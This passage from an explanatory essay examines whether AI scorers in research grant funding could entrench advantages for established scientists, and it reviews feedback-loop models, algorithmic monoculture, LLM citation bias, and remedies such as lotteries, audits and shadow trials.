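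A citation-trained evaluator partly avoids this, because it can learn from published papers regardless of who funded them. Some projects that one funder rejects will win money elsewhere. But these projects may be unusually good or have unusually persistent applicants, so they are a poor guide to how the other rejected projects would have done. If every funder uses the same scorer, rejected applicants may also have few other places to get funding.

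### When would a gap grow?

An example with invented numbers shows what determines whether the loop widens or closes a gap. Two groups do equally good work, but the first has $r$ times as much funding as the second. After a few years, the first group has $r^a$ times as many citations, where $a$ measures how strongly funding affects citations. If $a$ is 0.5, four times the funding brings twice the citations.

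The funder then uses a scorer trained on those citations to divide the next budget, which raises the citation ratio to the power $k$. The new funding ratio is

$$(r^a)^k = r^{ak},$$

and after $n$ rounds it is $r^{(ak)^n}$. If $ak$ is above 1, the gap grows. If it is below 1, the gap shrinks. The table starts from a ratio of 1.2, which is a budget split of about 55 to 45.

| $ak$ | After 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds |
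|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.24 | 1.57 | 3.09 |
| 1.0 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 0.9 | 1.18 | 1.11 | 1.07 |
| 0.8 | 1.16 | 1.06 | 1.02 |

A starting ratio of 1.2 is realistic, because a 1 percent penalty on scores as tightly bunched as Gemma's would produce about that ratio.

Because the two groups are equally good, their entire citation gap comes from status advantage. If the developers could remove a quarter of this advantage, measured on a logarithmic scale, before training the scorer, $ak$ would fall from 1.2 to 0.9 and the gap would start to shrink. If $ak$ were 1.6, the same correction would lower it only to 1.2, and the gap would still grow, but more slowly.

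The value of $k$ depends partly on how competitive the funding is. If scores follow a bell curve and the groups' averages differ only slightly, that difference affects the funding ratio about one and a half times as strongly when the funder supports the top 5 percent as when it supports the top 20 percent. Moving from 20 to 5 percent could therefore raise $ak$ from 0.8 to about 1.2 with the same scorer. This matters because success rates at funders such as UKRI have been falling.

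Some evidence about $a$ suggests that the loop may be weak. The Dutch study found no jump in citations at the funding line, and British winners did not get more citations overall than similar losers. If one grant adds almost nothing to a person's citations, $a$ is close to zero and a gap of this kind would soon close. But these comparisons cover individuals near the funding line. The effect could be larger for a laboratory that wins several grants and can hire more people. No study has measured $a$ and $k$ together for an AI scorer.

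The loop is also slow. If each round takes five years, from the award to a useful number of citations, ten rounds take 50 years. With $ak$ at 1.2, a ratio of 1.2 would grow to only 1.30 after a decade. Funders would have time to notice the problem if they kept the necessary data.

The illustration leaves out most of the complications of real funding. Real groups differ in quality, and a better group should be ahead, so closing every gap would be a mistake. The illustration also leaves out chance, so two groups that start level stay level, whereas in the urn model they drift apart. Money from other funders would weaken the loop, as would a limit on how much a group can usefully spend. The application route could strengthen the loop if rejected applicants stop applying. Newcomers also have no citations for the formula to use.

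### A simulated research community

In the *Science Utopia?* simulation, language models choose research topics, review papers and award grants, and each year's results affect the next. The funding panels consider each applicant's accepted and rejected papers, and researchers who run out of money leave.

Three of the simulations followed 5,000 researchers each for ten years. The researchers began with nearly equal resources, but inequality grew steadily. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one person has everything, rose from about 0.04 to 0.36. About half the researchers had left by the end. Yet narrow winners gained no detectable advantage in the separate runs described earlier.

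Luck can reconcile these results. If every researcher had a one-in-five chance of a grant each year, regardless of past success, the number of grants per person would have a Gini coefficient of about 0.35 after ten years. The simulation measures a slightly different quantity, but the example shows that rising inequality is poor evidence of cumulative advantage when everyone starts out equal.

The simulated reviewers normally did not see who wrote a paper. When they saw the first author's name and institution, they raised their scores by 0.055 points on a five-point scale, and by 0.077 points in a follow-up with 120 papers. The names were pseudonyms, so the reviewers can't have recognised a famous author. The increase looks more like the small advantage named papers had over anonymous ones in the audit by Howell and colleagues.

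The simulation also reproduced some of the difficulty that unusual work faces. Reviewers accepted 48 percent of the papers closest to their authors' recent research and 22 percent of those furthest from it. But among accepted papers, those furthest away had about twice as many citations after three years. A scorer trained on the reviewers' decisions would give such papers lower scores, while one trained on citations might give them higher scores, at least among papers that reviewers accepted.

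*Science Utopia?* comes closer to modelling the whole loop than any other simulation so far, but it leaves out the last step, retraining the scorer on the citations that the simulation produces. The same model, Qwen3-32B, made every judgement. The simulation can therefore show how advantage builds up under a fixed scorer, but not whether retraining makes the scorer more biased.

### One scorer for many funders

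An applicant rejected by one funder can usually try another. This works partly because reviewers disagree so much. Suppose each funder has a 50 percent chance of wrongly rejecting a strong proposal, and the applicant tries three. If the funders' mistakes are independent, all three will reject it 12.5 percent of the time. If all three use the same scorer on the same text, they will all reject it 50 percent of the time.

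*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) explains that institutions using the same model have perfectly correlated errors. Researchers call this algorithmic monoculture. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises a 2021 result by Kleinberg and Raghavan, who showed that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker yet lead to worse overall results than independent, noisier judgements. It also cites Peng and Garg, who found that monoculture can help applicants find suitable matches but makes outcomes much more variable for those at high risk of rejection.

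The number of grants would not necessarily fall, because if the scorer wrongly rejects a proposal at every funder, the money goes to another proposal. But the same applicants would lose each time, and without funding they would produce fewer papers, so the next scorer would have less of their kind of work to learn from.

Getting several opinions from the same model doesn't help much. If $N$ forecasters are equally accurate and their errors correlate at $\rho$, together they carry about as much information as

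$$\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports an error correlation of 0.68 between copies of the same model that answered forecasting questions separately. At that level, ten copies are worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. A simulated market of ten copies was right 67.6 percent of the time, no better than the 70.2 percent for one copy working alone.

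Using models from different companies may not help much either. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic sets of 30 papers on one machine learning topic, drawn at random from a pool of 120. Each model wrote a short review or position piece and could cite at most ten of the papers. The titles and abstracts were real, but the researchers invented the authors' names, shuffled the dates and hid the journals and citation counts.

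The models still favoured the same papers. The most popular tenth of the papers received between 23 and 30 percent of each model's citations, compared with 15.6 percent for random choice. The average correlation between two models' preferences was 0.65. The models tended to choose papers on core methods and theory over applied work, such as 3D object detection. When Alemohammad and colleagues used models to rewrite the titles and abstracts, preferences hardly changed, so they must have depended more on the content than the wording.

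Mixing all eleven models equally removed only 28 percent of the excess overlap between their reference lists. An optimised mixture removed 45 percent, and most of the improvement came from dropping the models with the strongest preferences.

This matters for the Matthew effect because attention became concentrated without any visible sign of status. The models may have learned from past citations what a highly cited paper looks like, or they may simply rate the same papers as useful. Alemohammad and colleagues leave both possibilities open. They argue against simple relevance because eight human experts choosing from the same sets showed no shared preference. But one person completed 41 of the experts' 53 tasks, and the experts' choices in one half of the tasks did not predict those in the other. The tasks may have been too open-ended for the experts to form a stable view of which papers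 mattered.

The experiment also involved choosing references, which isn't the same as scoring proposals. More generally, *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) finds that estimates of excess agreement can almost disappear depending on how much agreement researchers expect from independent models. Two good scorers should both rate an excellent proposal highly. The danger for applicants is shared mistakes, and identifying those requires a separate measure of quality.

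### Writing for the score

Applicants will also respond to a scorer once they have some idea of what it rewards. Perdomo and colleagues treat this as a form of performative prediction. In their simulation of credit scoring, people change details such as how many credit lines they have open to get a better score, without changing their real risk of default. In a proposal, the equivalent would be adding a fashionable method that the project doesn't need.

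Tuning a proposal to the scorer would be especially easy with open models, which some funders might prefer for confidentiality. An applicant could download the same model, score fifty drafts and submit the highest-scoring one. Developers can also train a model to write for a scorer, as Tong and colleagues did with Scientific Thinker. If many funders used the same scorer, applicants could tune a proposal once and benefit with all of them.

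It is hard to predict who would benefit most if applicants tailored their proposals to an AI scorer. Large laboratories have staff who can study the scorer and past results to test their guesses against. But help with drafting is now cheap, and a newcomer who has never seen a winning proposal may gain more from it than an experienced applicant. The effect on which topics researchers propose is more worrying. If a scorer undervalues an area, the safest response for applicants is to stop proposing work in it, which leaves the funder with even less evidence that the scorer was wrong.

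Retraining can remove the reward for a trick once everyone uses it, but applicants will then look for another. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of research on performative prediction, describes methods that prevent large jumps between one version of a model and the next. These could stop a scorer from swinging between extremes, but they wouldn't correct a bias that stayed the same from version to version.

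### The training data are already changing

Language models can affect citations even if no funder uses them to score research, because scientists use them to find references. Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias*, removed the citations from machine learning papers and asked models to suggest references. The suggestions resembled the original citations but leaned more towards highly cited papers. This bias remained after the researchers accounted for the papers' age, title length, number of authors and place of publication.

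*How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?* (Algaba, Holst and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment across many fields. The researchers gave GPT-4o the title, abstract and other details of 10,000 papers and asked it to suggest references. It produced about 275,000, and they could match roughly 43 percent to real publications. More than 60 percent of the matched references were among the most-cited 1 percent for their field and year, over twice the share in the papers' actual reference lists.

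To test whether the model was simply remembering famous papers and inventing the rest, Algaba and colleagues compared its real suggestions with an equal number of the most-cited references from each original paper. The model's suggestions still had more citations. The bigger limitation is that GPT-4o worked from memory, with no search tool. Researchers now often use models that search the literature. These models may find less famous papers, or they may reproduce the search engine's rankings.

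Other results are more mixed. *Citing Less Critically* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared six models' citations with those in 1,746 papers on language processing. The models cited popular and older papers more often than the human authors did, but they also cited people further outside the authors' circle of collaborators. In the 2025 experiment, GPT-4o suggested fewer self-citations than the human authors had made. Models could therefore reduce the advantage of personal connections while increasing the advantage of fame.

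Evidence from published work agrees with the experiments. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and preprints for titles that don't exist. Ordinary typing errors also produce missing titles, so the study compared the rate with the rate before language models became common. It estimates that the four collections studied gained about 147,000 invented references in 2025.

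Many of these references name real scientists. Compared with scientists named in real references from the same month and field, they had published 69 percent more papers, had 58 percent more citations, and were 6.4 percentage points more likely to have male names. The people who cited invented work tended to be much less experienced, so newcomers were giving false credit to established scientists. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found an example in computing education, a reference with a real paper's title that listed only prominent scholars who hadn't written it.

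Invented references are still rare, at about 0.4 percent of references on arXiv in August 2025, and a title that doesn't exist may never enter a citation database. The real references in the same papers matter more. Zhao and colleagues found that these also went to more productive and more cited authors than the references in comparable papers did. Language models are a plausible cause, but inexperienced authors might also cite famous researchers without AI.

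The evidence on gender is less consistent. *Who Gets Cited?* (2025) summarises earlier studies which found that gender and country biases were weaker in models' references than in real citations, or that the models slightly corrected them. Those studies tested the references that models suggest, while Zhao and colleagues measured the references that ended up in papers.

Proposals are changing as well. In *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact*, Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026) combined public data on all awards from 2021 to 2025 with confidential applications that two large American universities had submitted to the NIH and the National Science Foundation (NSF). They used the word choice in each abstract to estimate how much of it a language model had written, then measured how closely the abstract resembled projects that the same agency had funded the year before.

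Abstracts with more signs of AI writing were closer to recently funded work at both the NSF and the NIH. Awards at the 75th percentile of AI use were closer than those at the 25th by about 5 percentile points at the NSF and about 4 at the NIH. At the NIH, the same difference in AI use was associated with a chance of funding about 4 percentage points higher. AI use had no clear link with funding success at the NSF.

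These comparisons are between proposals from the same investigator, so a tendency for better scientists to use more AI can't explain them. But a scientist might use AI more for a safe, routine project than for an ambitious one, and the type of project would then explain both the similarity and the success. Qian and colleagues therefore describe their results as associations. They did rule out the possibility that AI rewording alone makes proposals more similar to past awards. When they had a model rewrite abstracts from 2021, the new versions were no closer to past awards than the originals. This suggests that the proposals with more AI writing differed in their ideas as well as their style.

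As far as the researchers know, people made these funding decisions. In Northwestern University's *Chatbots are changing who wins research grants*, Qian speculates that reviewers may prefer incremental projects that will reliably produce several papers, and that AI helps applicants present their work that way. NIH awards with more AI writing led to about 5 percent more papers in the first year or two, but no clear increase in highly cited ones.

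The study compares each investigator only with themselves, so it doesn't show whether established applicants gained more than newcomers. It matters for AI scoring because newly funded proposals are already becoming more like those funded earlier. A scorer trained on recent NIH awards would learn from that narrower set. If applicants then used AI to write proposals that resembled those awards, the scorer would probably rate them highly, and its developers might mistake the high ratings for evidence that it could identify good research.

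## What could keep an AI scorer from adding to the advantage?

Developers can interrupt this loop by changing what a scorer learns, and funders by changing how they use its scores or how they divide the money. Funders have tried some of these remedies in real funding rounds, but not with an AI scorer.

### Changing what the model learns

The easiest improvement is to use field-normalised citations, which stop a model from marking down good work in small fields. The field-and-date matching behind SciJudge has much the same effect. Neither corrects for the extra citations that famous authors get within their own field.

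Training on pairs of papers by the same author would go further. Both papers in a pair share the author's status, so relying on status would not help the model choose between them. Tong and colleagues used such pairs only for testing. Pairing papers by institution instead would provide many more pairs, but the model could still learn to favor famous scientists.

Pairs of papers by the same author do seem informative. *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (2025) compares the submissions that authors ranked highest and lowest among their own. In one early period, the highest-ranked papers averaged 1.62 citations, more than twice as many as the lowest-ranked. These rankings could even replace citations as a training target, at least until authors learned that the rankings affected funding and had a reason to rank their papers strategically.

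The drawback of training on same-author pairs is that the model learns nothing from differences between authors, some of which reflect real differences in quality. If one laboratory always runs careful controls and another never does, the model can't learn from their same-author pairs that controls matter.

A related problem is that statistical removal can subtract real differences in quality along with the effect of fame. Developers estimate how much citations rise with the authors' earlier record, then subtract that amount. *Bias at the Borderline* (2026), a study of close decisions in peer review, adjusts citations for the authors' earlier citation reach so that the Matthew effect isn't mistaken for quality. Suppose papers from famous laboratories deserve 6 points on average, papers from unknown laboratories deserve 4, and fame adds 1 point's worth of citations. The averages measured by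 citations are then 7 and 4. A developer who sees only citations will subtract the whole gap of 3, although 2 of those points are quality.

| Paper | True quality | Citations | After subtracting 3 | After subtracting 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, famous laboratory | 7 | 8 | 5 | 7 |
| B, unknown laboratory | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| C, famous laboratory | 5.5 | 6.5 | 3.5 | 5.5 |

The raw citations wrongly rank C above B. The full correction fixes that but wrongly ranks B above A. Only subtracting 1 gives the right order, and developers can't tell from the citation counts that 1 is the right number. They have to get that number from a study that isolates the effect of status. The HHMI study did this only for scientists who were already eminent, so developers would have to guess the figure for everyone else.

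Some methods that sound like they correct for status still use it. *From Newborn to Impact* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a "bias-aware" citation predictor, where bias means poor accuracy on rarely cited papers. The model first estimates how much early exposure a paper will get, partly from the prestige of the journal or conference, and then predicts citations from that estimate and the paper's other features. Training gives extra weight to whichever group of papers the model predicts worst. This cut prediction errors by about 13 percent. But the model still uses the authors' reputations, and prestige still affects its predictions through exposure.

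An AI scorer could also be trained on something other than citations. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) uses records of institutional decisions, which it describes as imperfect proxies for quality. If the people who made those decisions could see the authors' names, the records will contain a status bonus too. The UK government's Metascience Unit is running a competition to find AI indicators of novelty, according to its *A year in metascience (2025)*, though novel work isn't always good.

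Replication results are harder for fame to distort, because an author's reputation doesn't affect whether an experiment works. But they only show whether a finding is correct, not whether the question was worth funding, and there are far too few of them to replace SciJudge's citation pairs. Experts could judge both correctness and importance by comparing two papers five or ten years after publication, with the names removed, although they would recognise the most famous papers. The most practical approach is probably to train on citations first and then correct the model with a few thousand of these blind comparisons.

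### Using the scores more cautiously

A prestige audit is cheap enough for a funder to repeat before every round, using its own past proposals. Its precision depends mostly on the number of proposals. Suppose the effect of a university's name varies between proposals with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. With enough runs per proposal, an audit of 400 proposals has a standard error of 0.015 points and could detect a penalty of 0.047 points, or 1 percent of Gemma's average score. An audit of ten proposals has a standard error of 0.095 points and would probably miss it. Even a large audit tests only the status signals it changes, so passing doesn't show that a scorer is fair.

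Funders can also limit how they use AI scores. *Governing AI-assisted evaluation in public innovation funding* (Almeida, 2026) distinguishes AI that informs a decision from AI that determines it. A funder could send proposals on which the AI and the reviewers disagree to more reviewers, instead of rejecting proposals with low AI scores. The UK Metascience Unit reports that in a UK trial of distributed peer review, the reliability of the scores rose from 0.4 with three reviewers to 0.7 with nine.

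Some funders support proposals that divide reviewers by using a "golden ticket", which lets one reviewer approve a proposal that the others would reject. The Danish foundation Villum Fonden has used it since 2017, and the US National Science Foundation has proposed trials. Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, tested the idea on 10,625 papers that ICLR had rejected. If the conference had accepted 10 percent more papers each year, choosing those with the highest average scores would have yielded papers that ranked 7.75 percentile points higher in later citations than choosing those with one unusually enthusiastic reviewer. Choosing by a single enthusiastic reviewer did about as well as drawing lots.

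This is only indirect evidence about golden tickets, because no reviewer in the study had one. Wang measured enthusiasm by the gap between a paper's two highest scores, and a reviewer with a single ticket might use it more wisely. The study also measured success by citations, which would miss good work that nobody noticed. Still, it suggests that disagreement among reviewers is a better reason to seek another opinion than to award a grant.

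### Funding some low-scored proposals

To learn how rejected projects would have done, a funder has to support some of them. If it chooses them at random, with known chances, it can estimate the average result for the whole rejected group as

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{funded}} \frac{y_i}{p_i},$$

where $N$ is the number of rejected proposals in the draw, $y_i$ is the result of project $i$ and $p_i$ is the chance it had of being drawn. If a funder draws 20 of 1,000 rejected proposals, each one stands for 50. The chances can differ, so a proposal just below the line could have a 1 in 10 chance and a weak one a 1 in 100 chance.

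If 6 of the 20 projects succeed, the estimate is 30 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 15 to 52 percent. After five such rounds, with 30 successes in 100 projects, the range narrows to about 22 to 40 percent. A funder would therefore need results from several rounds, or from several partners, before retraining a scorer on them.

Something similar happened by accident in 2009, when an American stimulus law gave the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute extra money. Wang recounts that the institute funded 458 standard research grants that met its ranking cutoff and another 165 that it would otherwise have rejected. The extra grants were smaller and shorter, but their citation impact per million dollars was not significantly different from that of the others. The institute didn't choose the extra projects at random, so this is weak evidence about rejected proposals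 in general, but it does suggest that funding a few of them need not waste much money.

If a funder gave 2 percent of its budget to low-scored projects, some better-rated applicants would lose out. If the low-scored projects were half as productive as the ones they displaced, the funder would lose 1 percent of its output. That loss seems reasonable for learning whether its low scores predict poor results, provided that experts first remove projects that are unsafe or impossible.

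### Could AI weaken insider networks?

Some researchers see AI scoring as a remedy for the Matthew effect. Mangalam (2025), in *Breaking the gatekeepers*, argues that American grant panels have become a closed circle of senior scientists who favour their own networks and mark down new ideas. Developers can hide an applicant's identity from an AI, measure its biases and retrain it, whereas human committees rarely correct their biases even when they know about them.

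This argument has some merit. Wennerås and Wold found a large bonus for applicants with a tie to a Swedish committee, and a model has no former students or co-authors to favor. A model is also much easier to audit than a panel. But Mangalam also wants AI to consider publication history, citation patterns and how productively applicants used earlier grants, and to learn from the results of past decisions. Those inputs would bring back much of the advantage that hiding names removes, and retraining on those results would start the feedback loop. The argument works best for a scorer that receives only the proposal and learns from a target that depends little on status.

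### Lotteries near the funding line

In a partial lottery, a funder awards the best proposals, rejects the worst and draws lots among the rest. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2026) lists funders in New Zealand, Switzerland, Britain, Germany, Austria and elsewhere that have adopted some version of this. The lottery stops panels from using a famous name to break ties and saves them the time they would spend on tiny differences.

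A lottery does much less to correct a bias already in the scores. Suppose ten applicants from famous laboratories deserve each whole-number score from 60 to 90, and a scorer gives all of them one extra point. If every score of 80 or more wins a grant, the ten who deserved 79 now win. If the funder instead funds everyone above 84 and gives those from 75 to 84 a 50 percent chance, the extra point moves ten people into the lottery and ten from the lottery to a certain grant. Each of these 20 people is 50 percentage points more likely to win, so the laboratories still get ten extra grants on average, with the unfair gain spread over more people.

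An analysis by the UK's Natural Environment Research Council (NERC, 2025) suggests the same. In 2023, NERC began drawing lots among proposals in its second-highest tier. Gaps in award rates by sex, ethnicity and disability were smaller than in its earlier schemes, but the difference could be due to chance, and the draws happened to favour the groups that usually do worse. Even a lottery among all fundable proposals could not have reduced the gaps much. NERC did not measure fame, but the same limit would apply to gaps by fame.

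The Volkswagen Foundation, a German private funder, let a jury pick some winners and drew others by lot from the same pool of applicants. The lottery brought in more early-career researchers and more women, according to DORA (2025), an organisation that campaigns for better research assessment. The increase in early-career researchers matters for the Matthew effect because they have had the least time to build a reputation.

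The British Academy, which funds the humanities and social sciences, has used a lottery to award its small grants since 2022. Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025) compared the scheme with two of the Academy's fellowships before and after the change, and estimate that the lottery attracted about 500 more applicants a year. Lotteries may therefore help by encouraging people to apply who had assumed they would lose. But applications also rose from the Russell Group, an association of large research universities, so not all the new applicants were outsiders. More applicants also mean lower odds for each, and the Academy funded only 19 percent of applicants in its 2025–26 round.

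The UK Metascience Unit concludes that the evidence is too weak to call partial lotteries a highly effective tool. That seems right, but lotteries could also help measure cumulative advantage. Winners and losers of a fair draw differ only by chance, so following both groups would give a better measure than a near-miss comparison can.

The design also matters. Goldberg and colleagues found that under existing designs, changing one review by one point can change an applicant's chance by more than 0.3. They propose making the chance rise steadily with the score instead. An applicant with score $u_i$ wins with probability

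$$p_i = \min\{1, \max\{0,\; w\,u_i + b\}\},$$

where $w$ sets how steeply the chance rises, and the funder chooses $b$ so that the chances add up to the number of grants. With two grants, $w = 2$ and $b = -0.6$, applicants who score 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9 have chances of 0, 0.2, 0.8 and 1. One reviewer's whim now matters less, but the applicant with 0.4 will still sometimes beat the one with 0.7. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) raises a similar objection to ordinary lotteries, in which a funder can support a proposal while rejecting one that is clearly better.

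### Should funding be less concentrated?

A cap on how much funding one person can hold limits how far any lead can grow, whatever the scorer's biases. There is a case for one in the United States, where Katz and Matter (2017) found that inequality in NIH funding had risen since 1985 and that investigators who started at the top tended to stay there. Funding also strongly predicted the usual measures of research performance, so a model trained on those measures would tend to favour people who already had funding.

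Whether concentrating funding is bad for science is a separate question. *Concentration or dispersal of research funding?* (Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen, 2019) reviewed 92 papers on the subject. Supporters of concentration argue that some research needs expensive equipment and large teams, that a few big grants cost less to administer than many small ones, and that the best scientists should have the means to do their best work. Supporters of dispersal argue that reviewers can't reliably pick the best scientists, so funding many is safer. They also worry that young researchers will leave if a few laboratories hold most of the money, and that large grants turn good scientists into managers.

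The two sides also disagree about how evenly funding is distributed. One study in the review argues that funding is spread more evenly than publications and citations would justify, while a Japanese study found that funding was distributed more unequally than publications.

The evidence on grant size favours spreading money across more, smaller grants, within limits. Of 19 studies that related grant size to performance, 17 found no benefit from larger grants, a negative effect, or benefits that levelled off or shrank above some size. Most of these studies are observational, but correcting their most likely bias would strengthen the result. If better scientists get bigger grants, a simple comparison should make those grants look more productive than they are. The studies' reliance on paper and citation counts is a better reason for doubt, because these counts may undervalue a telescope or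 a database that thousands of others use. Aagaard and colleagues also conclude that grants can be too small.

A single cap would be hard to set. At one NIH institute, output rose only modestly as a laboratory's funding increased beyond about $250,000 to $300,000, and fell above about $750,000. At another, returns began to shrink only above about $4.5 million per grant. Critics of an earlier NIH policy against concentration also complained about the extra reviewing it required. And a scientist who reaches one funder's cap can apply to another. In *Concentration of Danish research funding on individual researchers and research topics*, Madsen and Aagaard (2020) attribute Denmark's strong concentration partly to a lack of coordination between funders.

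These findings support taking some money from the best-funded laboratories, where another million seems to add little, but not giving every laboratory an equal share. They also don't show that every large laboratory owes its position to status.

### Bringing people and questions back

If advantage grows mainly because rejected applicants stop applying, the most direct remedy is to encourage the promising ones to try again. Traag and colleagues suggest feedback, mentoring or a faster route for proposals that narrowly missed funding. In the Dutch data, 40 percent of narrow losers later applied for the Vidi, compared with 59 percent of winners, and 25 percent of the losers who applied succeeded. If the losers had applied as often as the winners and succeeded at the same rate, about 15 percent of them would have won a Vidi instead of 10 percent, closing nearly a third of the gap.

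That may be optimistic, because the people who needed encouragement might have had weaker proposals than those who applied anyway. Canada's bridge grants may be one reason narrow losers did well there. A funder could test this cheaply by inviting a random half of its near-misses to reapply. An AI scorer could help choose whom to invite, since an unnecessary invitation does little harm, although more applications would add to an overloaded funder's work.

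Some research questions never come close to being funded. Trattner and LaRosa (2026), in *AI exposes what grant review really measures*, compare two projects on AI-driven news systems. One concerns a language with few speakers and has no dataset, no agreed measure of success and no partner. The other concerns English and already has data, measures and preliminary results. A panel can fairly call the second more feasible, but if it always decides that way, the first language stays poorly studied because it was poorly studied before. An unbiased scorer would make the same choice, because the second proposal is better prepared.

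Trattner and LaRosa expect this problem to grow. Now that AI can polish any application, panels may rely more on preliminary data and track records, which partly reflect earlier funding. They propose small preparation grants, which a funder would judge by how much uncertainty they could resolve. Such grants wouldn't depend on the scorer being right about a question with no data behind it. But the proposal has no trial results yet, and someone still has to decide which unready questions are worth preparing. Well-connected applicants may be better at making that case too.

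### A trial of an AI scorer

Funders could begin with a shadow experiment to learn whether an AI scorer narrows or widens the gap between established and lesser-known applicants. *Where next for partial randomisation of research funding?* (Stafford, Rombach and colleagues, 2023) describes this design, in which the funder makes its decisions as usual and also works out whom another method would have chosen. Stafford (2026) describes a UKRI-led experiment that tests whether agency staff can predict the least promising proposals. UKRI's planned retrospective trial of AI would be similar, but it would need to measure more than agreement with past decisions. It should score the same applications using four methods.

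| Method | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Reviewers and panel as usual | The present gap |
| Panel plus a general model that receives anonymous text | The effect of adding AI |
| Panel plus a citation-trained evaluator | The effect of learning from citations |
| Panel plus an evaluator corrected with blind expert comparisons | Whether a better target helps |

Suppose half the applicants are established, and 25 percent of them now win funding, compared with 15 percent of the others. A trial that split applicants between two methods would need about 10,600 applications to have a 90 percent chance of detecting a 5-point change in that 10-point gap. A shadow experiment puts every application through both methods, so it would need only about 3,700 if their decisions correlated at 0.3. Several funders could supply that many in a year or two.

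A shadow experiment can't show whether the newly chosen projects would have been good, or what a grant would have done for the people who won it. To find out, funders would need a live trial that randomly assigns applications to the usual panel or the most promising AI method, with the same success rate in each. In an example from Stafford and colleagues, detecting a moderate difference in results takes 264 funded projects, or 1,320 applications at a 20 percent success rate. One large funder would need 7.3 years just to award the grants, while six funders of that size could do it in about 15 months.

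Five years after the awards, experts who don't know who the authors are could compare the projects' results in pairs, and independent teams could repeat a sample of the main findings. Citations shouldn't be the main measure of quality, since they may contain the bias being tested. Each arm should also fund a few low-scored proposals at random, so that the comparison includes work the method would have rejected. If the gap narrows and quality doesn't fall, the scorer has probably removed an unearned advantage, but if quality falls, it may have removed useful information about the applicants instead.

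The trial should also follow all applicants, including those who lost, and record whether they applied again to any funder, how much they later received and whether they stayed in research. Follow-up should last at least eight years, because much of the Dutch gap in later funding appeared only after the fourth year. Halfway through, developers could retrain the scorer on the results from its own arm and audit both versions to see whether the new one gave established applicants a larger advantage. With 264 winners, the trial would detect only large effects on careers. But the shadow results would arrive first, so funders could drop any method that clearly widened the gap before using it to award grants.
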